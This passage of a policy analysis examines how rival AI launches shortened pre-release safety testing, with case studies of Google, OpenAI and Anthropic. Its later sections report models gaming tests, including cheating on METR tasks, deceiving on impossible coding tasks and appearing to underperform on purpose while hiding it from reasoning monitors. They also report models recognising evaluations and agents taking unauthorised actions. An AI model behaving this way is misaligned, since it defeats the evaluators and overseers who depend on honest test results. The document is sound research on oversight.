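The length of the testing window is the easiest measure to obtain, but it is not enough to judge outside testing. Charnock and colleagues also consider testers' access to the model and the information they have about it. Some testers can only send the model questions and read its answers. Others can see some of its internal workings or retrain it on their own data, and a few may be able to inspect and alter almost all of it. Testers also do better work if they know what data the developer used, which safeguards it added and what its own tests found. In three weeks or less, they can usually find obvious faults but lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

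A fuller measure would add the hours the developer's own staff spent on testing, the computing power they used, and whether they tested the version the public received. The most useful figure is probably the share of planned tests the developer finished before release. A plan written before the rival's launch shows what the developer would have done without that pressure. Few developers publish such plans, so an outsider would usually need leaked documents or an auditor.

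Changing the numbers in the example shows how misleading the testing window can be on its own:

| Release | Best testing time | Chance of an unfound fault |
|---|---|---|
| Major model, no rival launch | 4.4 weeks | 10% |
| Major model, after a rival launch | 1.6 weeks | 20% |
| Small update that starts with a 15% chance, no rival launch | 1.6 weeks | 10% |
| Major model, automated tests twice as fast, no rival launch | 3.6 weeks | 5% |
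| Major model, automated tests twice as fast, after a rival launch | 2.2 weeks | 10% |

Automation can hide the effect of competition. If a developer's tests worked twice as fast, it could respond to a rival's launch by cutting its testing window from 4.4 weeks to 2.2, and its model would be as safe as before. The launch would still have done harm, because without it the faster tests would have halved the risk. Gan finds something similar for safety research. When that research becomes 25% more productive, risk would fall from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same speed, but racing labs speed up, so it falls only to 66%.

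Charnock and colleagues think that limited access may be enough for a minor update, so a short access window is not suspicious in itself. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopaedia article, signatories can skip outside evaluation if they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. This gives a developer in a hurry a reason to present a large change as a small one, so researchers should compare releases that change a model by similar amounts and not simply accept the developer's description.

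The length of a system card is also a poor guide, since a long one may describe only shallow tests. Counting the tests that could have stopped the release is more informative, as is noting who ran them, what access the testers had and which tests they did not finish.

### Predictions that could fail

The following predictions apply to a developer that is close to releasing a major model, has no enforced safety minimum to meet, and is steadily losing customers to a rival's new model.

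**Evaluation depth.** The developer will finish fewer of its planned slow tests, such as trials with human experts or tests designed specifically for the new model, but will keep most of the quick automated ones. The schedule should shrink by more than the number of tests, because structural biologists who imagined a rival expected to finish a third sooner but drop few of their checks. The prediction fails if developers complete as many of their planned slow tests after strong rival launches as at other times.

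Outside red teams will lose time and access before internal ones do, because the staff who arrange their secure access and answer their questions are busiest just before a launch. Red-teaming for faults that customers would notice should be cut less than red-teaming for rare catastrophes. Evidence against these predictions would be outside teams getting as many days and the same access for hurried releases as for other releases, or a developer cutting the work on everyday faults to protect the work on catastrophes.

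Developers will delay releases for safety less often and for less time, and will more often add safeguards instead. That can be a reasonable choice. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The remaining delays should mostly be responses to specific dangers, like the suspect engine parts that led Boeing to suspend flights. If a developer held back a finished model for weeks while losing customers, that would be strong evidence against this prediction, provided it had no reason to wait other than safety. A shortage of computing power can also delay a release, and the company may attribute that delay to caution.

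**Disclosure.** Developers will keep publishing what they must, or what outsiders would discover anyway, and will delay or omit the rest, particularly minor faults and unfinished tests. This prediction is wrong if system cards for hurried releases appear on launch day and report as many unfavourable results as other cards. Developers may also reveal incidents in clusters, as carmakers do with recalls. Mascellino reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that models had reached beyond their test environments. This looks like a cluster, but the first report may have prompted the other companies to check for similar incidents. Knowing when each company discovered its incidents would help show whether any had delayed disclosure.

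Comparisons between cases would test the six conditions. A cheaper rival should lead to lasting cuts in testing staff and budgets, while a more capable one should shorten the testing window without affecting the budget. If regulators enforced the EU's 20 business days, many windows should last almost exactly that long. If developers respond the same way regardless of the rival's strengths, their own finances and the rules they face, then the conditions taken from older industries do not apply to AI.

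### Objections to the analogy

Some of the evidence concerns inconveniences such as late flights, but the hospital studies also measured deaths, and two aircraft crashed after Boeing's safety work suffered under commercial pressure. The airline accident rate did not jump after deregulation, even though competition grew sharply. AI developers may likewise cut only what matters little, but they have few equivalents of the legal minimum standards that airlines had to meet for pilots and maintenance.

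The objection is still partly right. A company that believes a disaster would destroy it has far more reason to be careful than one that expects carelessness to cause only late flights, although its managers may fail to recognise the danger, as at Boeing. The older evidence is therefore a better guide to how hard developers will work on safety than to how often disasters will happen.

Another objection is that businesses buy much of the AI that developers sell, and they can demand more than an airline passenger can. Trout reports that vendors practically need some kinds of liability and cyber insurance to sell to large companies, and describes economic models in which firms with very similar products compete so hard on safety that they take more care than is efficient. If business customers can judge safety, a rival's launch might therefore lead to more testing.

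But these customers mainly want protection from their own losses. The insurance policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which include some of the worst disasters testers look for. Business customers will probably protect tests for reliability and data security, but do less to protect tests of whether a model could help a stranger build a weapon. This prediction would be too pessimistic if large customers' contracts began to require finished tests for catastrophic risks before they would use a new model.

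Rival launches may also be too frequent to count as shocks. If a strong model appears every few weeks, developers may already plan for the pressure and test for less time than they would without competition. Comparing testing before and after one launch would then show little change, which could wrongly suggest that competition is harmless. Launches that surprised the incumbent are better to study, especially if the incumbent then moved up a release date it had already set.

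## Google after ChatGPT and OpenAI after DeepSeek, 2022 to 2025

ChatGPT is the clearest case so far of a launch that surprised an established AI developer. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022, and within three weeks managers at Google had declared a "code red", Nico Grant and Cade Metz (2022) reported in the New York Times article *A New Chat Bot Is a ‘Code Red’ for Google's Search Business*. OpenAI was the incumbent in two later episodes. It launched GPT-4o in May 2024, one day before a Google event, and promised faster releases after the Chinese company DeepSeek published a strong model in January 2025.

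The first two episodes happened before the EU's code suggested how long outside tests should last, and both companies have since changed how they review models. None of the three episodes has produced a public record like Boeing's. Most of what outsiders know comes from employees who spoke to reporters, often anonymously and probably because they were unhappy.

### Google and Bard

Google presented a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021, well before ChatGPT's release, and let the public try a restricted version from August 2022. Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner (2023) reported in the Wall Street Journal's *How Google Became Cautious of AI and Gave Microsoft an Opening* that executives had turned down engineers who wanted to release an earlier chatbot, saying it did not meet the company's safety and fairness standards. Safety explains only part of the delay, because Google also had commercial reasons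 to wait. A chatbot that answers questions directly leaves less room for search advertising, and wrong answers would hurt a company that people trust for facts more than they would hurt a start-up.

The code red led Google to change its plans. In January 2023, Grant reported that the company now intended to show more than 20 AI products that year. According to an internal presentation, Google would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take and create a "green lane" for quicker fairness and ethics reviews. It announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft presented a search engine built on OpenAI's technology. An advertisement for Bard contained a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard opened to users in the US and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT.

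Grant and Karen Weise (2023) reported in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* that two Google reviewers had recommended blocking Bard's release because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Two people familiar with the process said that Jen Gennai, who ran the review group, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Davey Alba and Julia Love (2023) gave a similar account in Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, which drew on 18 current and former employees and on internal documents. One employee had found that Bard's advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash.

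Gennai disputed this account. She told the New York Times that reviewers were not supposed to judge whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had corrected wrong assumptions and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior managers had then approved a limited launch with more safeguards and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI was still a top priority.

Both sides agree that Gennai edited the review and that Bard launched anyway. The reviewers did their tests, so the episode provides little evidence about whether Google tested less. Managers did become more willing to accept the risks the reviewers had found, a change that Google's own presentation described. This fits the prediction that a developer under pressure will delay less often and add safeguards instead, since Google limited access at first and labelled Bard an experiment. It fits the theory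 about thin profits less well, because Google was one of the richest companies in the world and was hurrying to protect a business that was still very profitable.

### GPT-4o and Google's developer conference

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference opened. OpenAI was reacting to an event it expected, much as airlines cut fares before Southwest's first flight on a route.

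Three people told the Washington Post that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and that the safety team had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet it (Pranshu Verma, Nitasha Tiku and Cat Zakrzewski, 2024, *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe*). OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before those tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

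An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that ran the tests said a week had been enough to finish them, but admitted that the schedule had been tight and said OpenAI was rethinking its approach. Some of the strain may have come from inexperience in applying the company's first safety framework, which it had published only five months earlier.

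*Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (Seetharaman, 2024), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that executives wanted to get ahead of Google and that safety staff worked 20-hour days before GPT-4o's launch, with no time to double-check their results. A further analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. In August, OpenAI published a persuasion rating of "medium", a level at which its framework allowed release. A slower test might therefore have produced a different result without stopping the launch.

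OpenAI shortened only part of its testing. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes OpenAI's statement that outside red-teamers had versions of the model from early March, about ten weeks before the launch. The week of in-house tests came at the end. This contradicts the prediction that outside teams lose time first. A likely reason is that the final tests needed a nearly finished model, so once the launch date was fixed, any delay in training left less time for them.

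The harm to disclosure was clearer. OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card on 8 August, almost three months after the launch, so customers had been able to use the model without a full account of its tests. The research group METR dates its own report on the model to 7 August, on its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

OpenAI's original plan for releasing GPT-4o is disputed. In a lawsuit against the company, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, allege that OpenAI meant to release the model later in 2024 and moved the launch up when Altman learned the date of Google's event. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death. The allegation about the date is unproven, but if it is true, the company launched the model months earlier than planned.

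### The releases OpenAI said it would bring forward

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's best public model for step-by-step reasoning, on many mathematics and coding tests. OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of o1's output, while DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1's and also let anyone download the model. A week later, the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

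Altman called R1 impressive and wrote on X that "we will pull up some releases". Few incumbents have said so openly that a rival changed their schedule. But it is surprisingly hard to find a release that came early:

- **o3-mini**, a smaller reasoning model, came out on 31 January. Altman had already promised it for around the end of January when he previewed it in December.
- **o3**, the full model, was supposed to follow shortly afterwards. In February, Altman said that OpenAI would fold it into GPT-5 instead. He reversed that decision in April, and o3 came out on 16 April, later than the December plan but earlier than the February one.
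- **Deep research**, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, came out on 2 February. It is the most plausible candidate, since OpenAI had announced no earlier date for it.

OpenAI published the system card for deep research on 25 February 2025, more than three weeks after the first paying customers got access. The company said it had finished rigorous safety tests before the launch. If so, competition may at most have delayed the disclosure, and nobody has shown that DeepSeek caused the delay.

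DeepSeek was also a different kind of rival from Google. METR evaluated DeepSeek's V3 and R1 without the company's involvement and published the results in February and March 2025, after both models were public. An American developer that gave testers a month before release would be competing with one that, judging by METR's list, had given them no early access.

### The Financial Times report

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, citing eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. According to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), which summarises the report, testers had six months to examine GPT-4 and less than a week for o3. They discovered some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months. One person testing o3 called the change "a recipe for disaster" and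 said tests had been more thorough when the technology was less important.

The sources also objected to what they were testing. OpenAI sometimes gave them a less advanced version than the one it released, or relied on results from an earlier model. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that some researchers thought the company no longer tested rigorously whether its models could help with biological weapons. These complaints matter as much as the time allowed for testing, because even a long test of an earlier version can miss a fault that later training introduces.

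Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also said automation had sped up its tests. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework.

Automation is a reasonable explanation for part of the change, but OpenAI may have used the saved time to launch sooner rather than to find more faults. The testers evidently thought it had, though they may have been the employees and contractors most likely to complain.

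The link to DeepSeek is weak. The sources blamed competition, but accounts of the report differ on which competitors they meant. City AM names Google, Meta and xAI. Jikguard says the pressure came especially from freely downloadable models like DeepSeek's, and Windows Central also mentions DeepSeek. The comparison with GPT-4 is also a problem, because OpenAI finished training that model in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed and before OpenAI had a serious commercial rival in chatbots. A fall from six months to one week between 2023 and 2025 could have happened at any point in those two years.

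### Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and the model led many of the public benchmarks. Maxwell Zeff (2025) reported in TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* that Google had not published a card because the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said the company had already run safety tests and red-teaming and would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and a longer one at the end of that month.

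The "experimental" label made little practical difference to users, who could already use the model. TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025) reported that Google released the model before giving access to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. Google said other outside testers had examined the model.

Doshi linked the faster releases to keeping up in a fast-moving industry, so competition probably played a part, but there is no good evidence that DeepSeek in particular was responsible. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash as an experiment without a model card in December 2024, the month before R1, so the practice predates R1. The model still had no card when Zeff wrote in April 2025, although it was generally available by then.

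A developer can easily publish less safety information by deciding that a release does not count as a new model. OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. A 2026 forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, objects to OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.4 Pro. It argues that OpenAI clearly regarded GPT-5.4 Pro as a separate model, because the company priced it much higher and listed it separately for software developers. The post concedes that many other labs publish far too little to judge their models' risks.

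### How long outside testers had

Companies and testers have stated the length of testing windows often enough to build a dated series, which can show whether the windows shrank after DeepSeek. The longest list is by miclchen, who made it with an AI model's help, spot-checked it, and advises readers to verify entries in the original documents. For some of the most important entries, the developer or the tester has given the same dates directly.

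| Model and release | Outside tester | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Invited experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 10 weeks | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | A week | METR |
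| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Outside evaluators | A week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access 4 weeks before | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | miclchen |
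| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |

The rows are not all comparable. The early ones cover broad red-teaming by invited experts, while most later ones cover a specialist group running prepared tests. Some rows give the time spent testing, and others give the time between first access and release. The figures can differ even for one model. OpenAI wrote in its system card that METR's work on o3 and o4-mini took 15 days, but METR described it as three weeks. The Financial Times's sources had less than a week for o3, presumably because OpenAI brought in testers at different times. Companies also choose whether to disclose a testing window. miclchen's list has no figure for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, weeks after Google's Gemini 3.

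METR's tests of OpenAI's models are the most consistent part of the series, and they did not get shorter after DeepSeek released R1. METR had six days to test o1-preview in September 2024, four months before R1. It had a week for GPT-4.5 in February 2025, then 15 days for o3, about three weeks for GPT-5 and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When OpenAI gave METR those six days, it was about to release the first widely available model of a new kind, and no rival had just overtaken it. This suggests that the wish to be first can shorten tests, just as the fear of falling behind can.

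So the short windows are part of a longer trend. The largest drop probably came between GPT-4 and o1-preview, as OpenAI went from having almost no commercial rivals to having several. Competition could explain the drop, but models also began to come out more often and in smaller steps, and testers built up reusable sets of tests. One unhurried model is not enough to separate these explanations. We also can't rule out from this series that DeepSeek kept the windows from growing faster in early 2025.

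Anthropic mostly gave outside testers less time than OpenAI did, although it presents itself as unusually careful. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released the model the following Monday, five business days later. The EU code's period is 20 business days. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, sent their findings "on fairly short notice". Anthropic's own tests ran through the later stages of training and included monitoring about a tenth of the model's actions during internal coding work. Outside testers got less time than staff, but without an earlier, unhurried Claude release for comparison, this doesn't show that competition was the reason.

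GPT-5 came closest to the code's standard. METR received it on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before its release on 7 August. That was probably a coincidence, since the European Commission published the final code on the day METR's access began. Charnock and colleagues, writing in January 2026, found no company that appeared to have given outside testers more than 20 business days. They note that longer windows have a disadvantage, because the model may change so much before release that testers examine a version the public never uses.

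### What a week of testing leaves out

Short testing windows mattered more as the tests became harder to interpret. Apollo found that Sonnet 4.5 was rarely deceptive in its tests, but in 58% of cases the model's output stated unambiguously that it was being tested, against 22% for an earlier Claude model. Apollo could not rule out that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. Settling this requires new, more realistic scenarios, which take time to design. Apollo and UK AISI both described their findings as preliminary.

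Four months later, Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to miclchen, Apollo received one version on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, for a release on 5 February, and expected that developing suitable experiments would take significant time. This fits the prediction that hurried releases lose their slow, specially designed tests. METR had a milder form of this problem with o3. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it had used only simple "agent scaffolds", the software that lets a model work through a task in steps, and that more effort might have brought out higher scores.

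Testers sometimes need better methods or deeper access more than they need extra time. The joint American and British test of o1 in December 2024 was also "preliminary", which US AISI and UK AISI (2024) attributed partly to methods that were still evolving quickly. METR (2026) does not say how long it had to test GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, but it had much deeper access than it did for o3. OpenAI let METR read the model's raw reasoning, gave it a version without the usual guardrails and told it about incidents inside the company.

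METR still could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, because the model cheated so often. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR thinks some of the most important questions, such as whether models are learning to hide misbehaviour from the company's monitoring, require lasting access to the developer's internal systems and can't be settled by a traditional pre-release test of any length.

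As a condition of that access, METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its report. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on confidential information. A developer under pressure could therefore allow deep testing and still control what the public learns from it.

In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to a Financial Times report cited in Ticong (2026), *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Competition is only one possible reason. A few weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its cybersecurity tests, 17 of them by the previous Mythos model, and Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity tests while it tightened its controls. Anthropic had also restricted Mythos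 5.1 to selected American organisations, but it had restricted the previous model in the same way and still let UK AISI test it. Neither side has explained the change. Anthropic had not shut out all outside testers, since METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with the company that same month.

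## OpenAI after Gemini 3, November and December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and it overtook OpenAI's models on several public leaderboards. On 1 December Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, as managers at Google had done after ChatGPT's launch three years earlier. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3. The sequence of a rival's launch, an internal reaction and a release by the incumbent is clearer here than in any earlier episode. OpenAI also published system cards shortly before and shortly after Gemini 3's release, so outsiders can compare them.

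The comparison is less clean than it looks from the dates, because OpenAI was already under pressure when it released GPT-5.1, six days before Gemini 3. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had declared a milder "code orange" in October to speed up ChatGPT's growth. Gemini's monthly users had risen from 450 million in July to 650 million in October, according to Platformer, while ChatGPT's usage had been flat since the summer.

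### What the memo postponed

The Information first reported Altman's memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) confirmed it through its own sources, one of whom said Altman had called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* says The Wall Street Journal also obtained the memo. An Associated Press story in Newsday, based on the Journal's reporting, lists the aims as better speed, reliability and personalisation.

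To free up staff, Altman postponed advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and AI agents for shopping and health care. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that he had not cancelled them. The Journal added that the video generator Sora would pause for eight weeks.

None of these outlets reported that OpenAI had cut safety work, and everything on the list was a commercial product or feature. But they didn't report whether any of the people who moved to ChatGPT came from safety-testing teams, so the list doesn't rule out a cut.

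The memo may also have been less exceptional than the label "code red" suggests. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said the company had declared code reds before when it wanted everyone to focus on one goal (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025)).

In the part of the memo most relevant to safety, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and to reach the top of LM Arena, a website where people compare two answers and pick the one they prefer. User signals include one-click ratings and choices between answers. According to the Journal, OpenAI's heavy use of them in training had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, and families later sued OpenAI over suicides and delusions. OpenAI said it had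 since changed its training to limit the influence of user feedback, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review.

A leaderboard position is one of the most visible measures of quality, so this instruction fits the theory that competitive pressure shifts effort towards what buyers can see. But the instruction probably had little effect on GPT-5.2, which was due for release the following week.

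### Whether OpenAI moved the release forward

Some press reports said OpenAI had moved up the release of GPT-5.2. According to BGR's *ChatGPT's Big GPT-5.2 Upgrade Expected This Week*, The Verge reported on 5 December that the company was aiming for 9 December. BGR warned that the date could slip. A Reuters story carried by The Standard described the code red as an order to speed up development in response to Gemini 3.

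Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, rejected this account. She told reporters that the code red had helped with the release, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Simo said OpenAI had worked on the model for many months. Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that executives also said it was incorrect to view GPT-5.2 as a response to Gemini 3, and that Simo denied rushing the release.

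The memo supports Simo on one point. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), citing The Information, reports that Altman promised in the memo to release a new reasoning model the following week, so OpenAI had roughly settled the date before staff read it. But the competitive shock was Gemini 3, which came 13 days before the memo, and OpenAI could have moved the date in that time.

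A company can work on a model for many months and still launch it two weeks early, so a long development doesn't show whether the launch was moved up either. OpenAI said that some business customers had been trying GPT-5.2 for "several weeks", from which Kahn infers that the model was finished before the code red, but those customers may have had an earlier version. To decide between the accounts, an outsider would need the launch date that OpenAI had planned before 18 November, which OpenAI has not published.

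The Journal also reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that executives had overruled some employees who wanted to postpone the release to allow more time to improve the model. The newspaper did not mention safety as a reason or say which teams the employees worked in, so the report is evidence of haste but not of a dispute over safety.

The model's writing, at least, did suffer. Search Engine Journal reports that Altman later discussed this weakness and explained that with limited bandwidth "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". If OpenAI was willing to accept a fault that customers would quickly notice, it may have been willing to accept faults they wouldn't, though nobody has shown that it did.

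### Three system cards compared

The best public evidence about safety testing comes from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. It can be compared with the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). OpenAI published each card on the day it released the model the card covers.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
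|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2025 | 7 August | 12 November | 11 December |
| Scores for dangerous abilities | Biology, cybersecurity and AI research | None | Biology, cybersecurity and AI research |
| Outside testers named | METR, Apollo, SecureBio, Pattern Labs, Microsoft, FAR.AI, Gray Swan, and the US and UK government institutes | None | Apollo and Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) |
| Outside testing time | 3 weeks for METR, "several weeks" for Microsoft, 1 week for FAR.AI | Not stated | Not stated |

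GPT-5.2 seems to have had much less outside testing than GPT-5. More than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5, including 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and security who tried to get its help with planning violent attacks. OpenAI reported no comparable work for GPT-5.2. However, GPT-5.2 compares favourably with GPT-5.1. Its card has 26 pages and many scores for dangerous abilities, while the GPT-5.1 card has four pages and no such scores. OpenAI also based its conclusions about cybersecurity and AI research on final versions of GPT-5.2, but only on near-final versions of GPT-5.1.

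Some reduction since GPT-5 was reasonable, because GPT-5.2 was an update with largely the same safeguards, which outsiders had attacked at length before GPT-5's release. But the update was substantial. GPT-5's main reasoning model completed none of five simulated network attacks without hints, while GPT-5.2 completed six of nine. Kahn reports that on OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5.

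Much of that progress came before GPT-5.2, though. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November, had completed seven of the nine attacks, and METR had spent two weeks testing it. OpenAI could reasonably have relied on some of that testing for GPT-5.2. A fair comparison would need an earlier update of the same size that OpenAI released when no rival had just made a strong launch, and none exists.

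The thinner testing may have missed some of what GPT-5.2 knows about biology. On a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge that someone making a biological weapon would need, GPT-5.2 scored lower than earlier models because it refused more questions. If every refusal counts as a correct answer, its score is 83%, above the 80% that experts reached by consensus. For GPT-5, OpenAI had also prepared a version trained to answer instead of refusing, which gives a better idea of what a model knows. The GPT-5.2 card mentions no such version. Using one might not have changed the release, since OpenAI was already applying its stricter biological safeguards.

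OpenAI reported several unfavourable results for GPT-5.2. One test asked questions about missing charts and measured how often the model made up an answer. When the question demanded a strict format, such as a single number, GPT-5.2 made up an answer 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI said the model put following instructions ahead of admitting that it couldn't answer. This can be only part of the reason, because with a looser format the rate still rose from 34% for GPT-5.1 to 54% for GPT-5.2. Deception in impossible coding tasks also rose between the two models, from 17.6% to 25.6%, although OpenAI considered some of these cases benign. In a sample of ordinary use, deception fell from 7.7% to 1.6%.

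The faster version, GPT-5.2 Instant, was also easier to trick into giving forbidden answers. It resisted 87.8% of attempts, down from 97.6%. OpenAI blamed this partly on grading errors and said it would investigate the rest for future updates. The cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 also list declines that OpenAI planned to fix later, so releasing GPT-5.2 with a known weakness is not necessarily a sign of haste.

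### The loss OpenAI feared

On the day of the release, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had "less of an impact on our metrics than we feared", according to The Standard. Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* reports that he expected the code red to end by January. He had good reason to sound confident, since he was appearing beside the head of Disney, which had just announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Rivals may have contributed to the miss, as may a slowdown in growth that began before Gemini 3.

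Even if Altman was right, the milder outcome doesn't show that OpenAI was under little pressure. A company has to choose a release date before it knows how many customers it will lose. In the invented example of a developer deciding when to stop testing, the developer feared losing $100 million for each week of delay, so it tested for 1.6 weeks and accepted a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. Suppose it learns after release that the true loss would have been $60 million a week. It should have tested for 4·ln(150/60), or about 3.7 weeks, which would have reduced the chance to 12%.

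OpenAI had reasons to fear a large loss. It had signed computing contracts worth up to $1.4 trillion, and the Journal reported that the company might be unable to pay for them if rivals kept taking its customers. Goldman adds that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion, so even a temporary fall in users could be expensive. Altman's rule for a competitive threat was to "deal with it quickly".

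### How the predictions fared

The prediction about evaluation depth was that a hurried developer would drop slow tests and keep quick automated ones. The GPT-5.2 system card loosely fits this, with many automated benchmarks and little of the work with human experts that OpenAI reported for GPT-5. But OpenAI had reported even less of that work for GPT-5.1, which it released before Gemini 3. Only OpenAI's original test plan for GPT-5.2 could show whether it dropped any tests because of Google, and that plan is not public.

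The evidence on red-teaming is just as inconclusive. OpenAI named fewer outside testers than for GPT-5 and more than for GPT-5.1, and it didn't say how long they had to test the model. It called Apollo's work a full evaluation, but summarised it in one paragraph without figures. Testers the card doesn't name may still have examined the model.

There is slightly more support for the prediction that developers protect work on everyday faults better than work on catastrophes. In difficult conversations about mental health, the reasoning version's share of acceptable answers rose from 68% for GPT-5.1 to 92% for GPT-5.2. By contrast, OpenAI named no outside group that had tested GPT-5.2's biological abilities, although it used questions from SecureBio in its own tests. But lawsuits over users' suicides had probably made mental health a priority regardless of what Google did. OpenAI also doesn't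 appear to have loosened the model's limits to win users back. The review *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* criticizes the model as "heavily constrained and censored".

OpenAI executives refused a delay that some staff had requested, which is consistent with the prediction that developers under pressure delay less. This is only weak evidence about safety, since the known reason for the request was quality. OpenAI did postpone one feature, an "adult mode", from December to early 2026. Axios reports that Simo told reporters the company was still learning to identify teenagers without mistaking adults for them. That fits the prediction that the remaining delays would be responses to specific dangers, though the code red may also have left fewer people to work on the feature.

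The disclosure prediction mostly failed. OpenAI published the system card on launch day, whereas GPT-4o's came almost three months after launch. The card included results that made the model look worse than its predecessor. It also disclosed that OpenAI had run only 34 of the 40 tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark because of technical problems.

On 24 April 2026, more than four months after customers began using GPT-5.2, OpenAI added a section to the model's online card on how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. GPT-5.2 was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5, and in some tests it appeared to underperform on purpose without revealing this in its reasoning. OpenAI added a similar section to the GPT-5 card on the same day, so it was probably applying new tests to old models rather than publishing results it had held back.

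## Looser pledges and delayed models, 2025 to 2026

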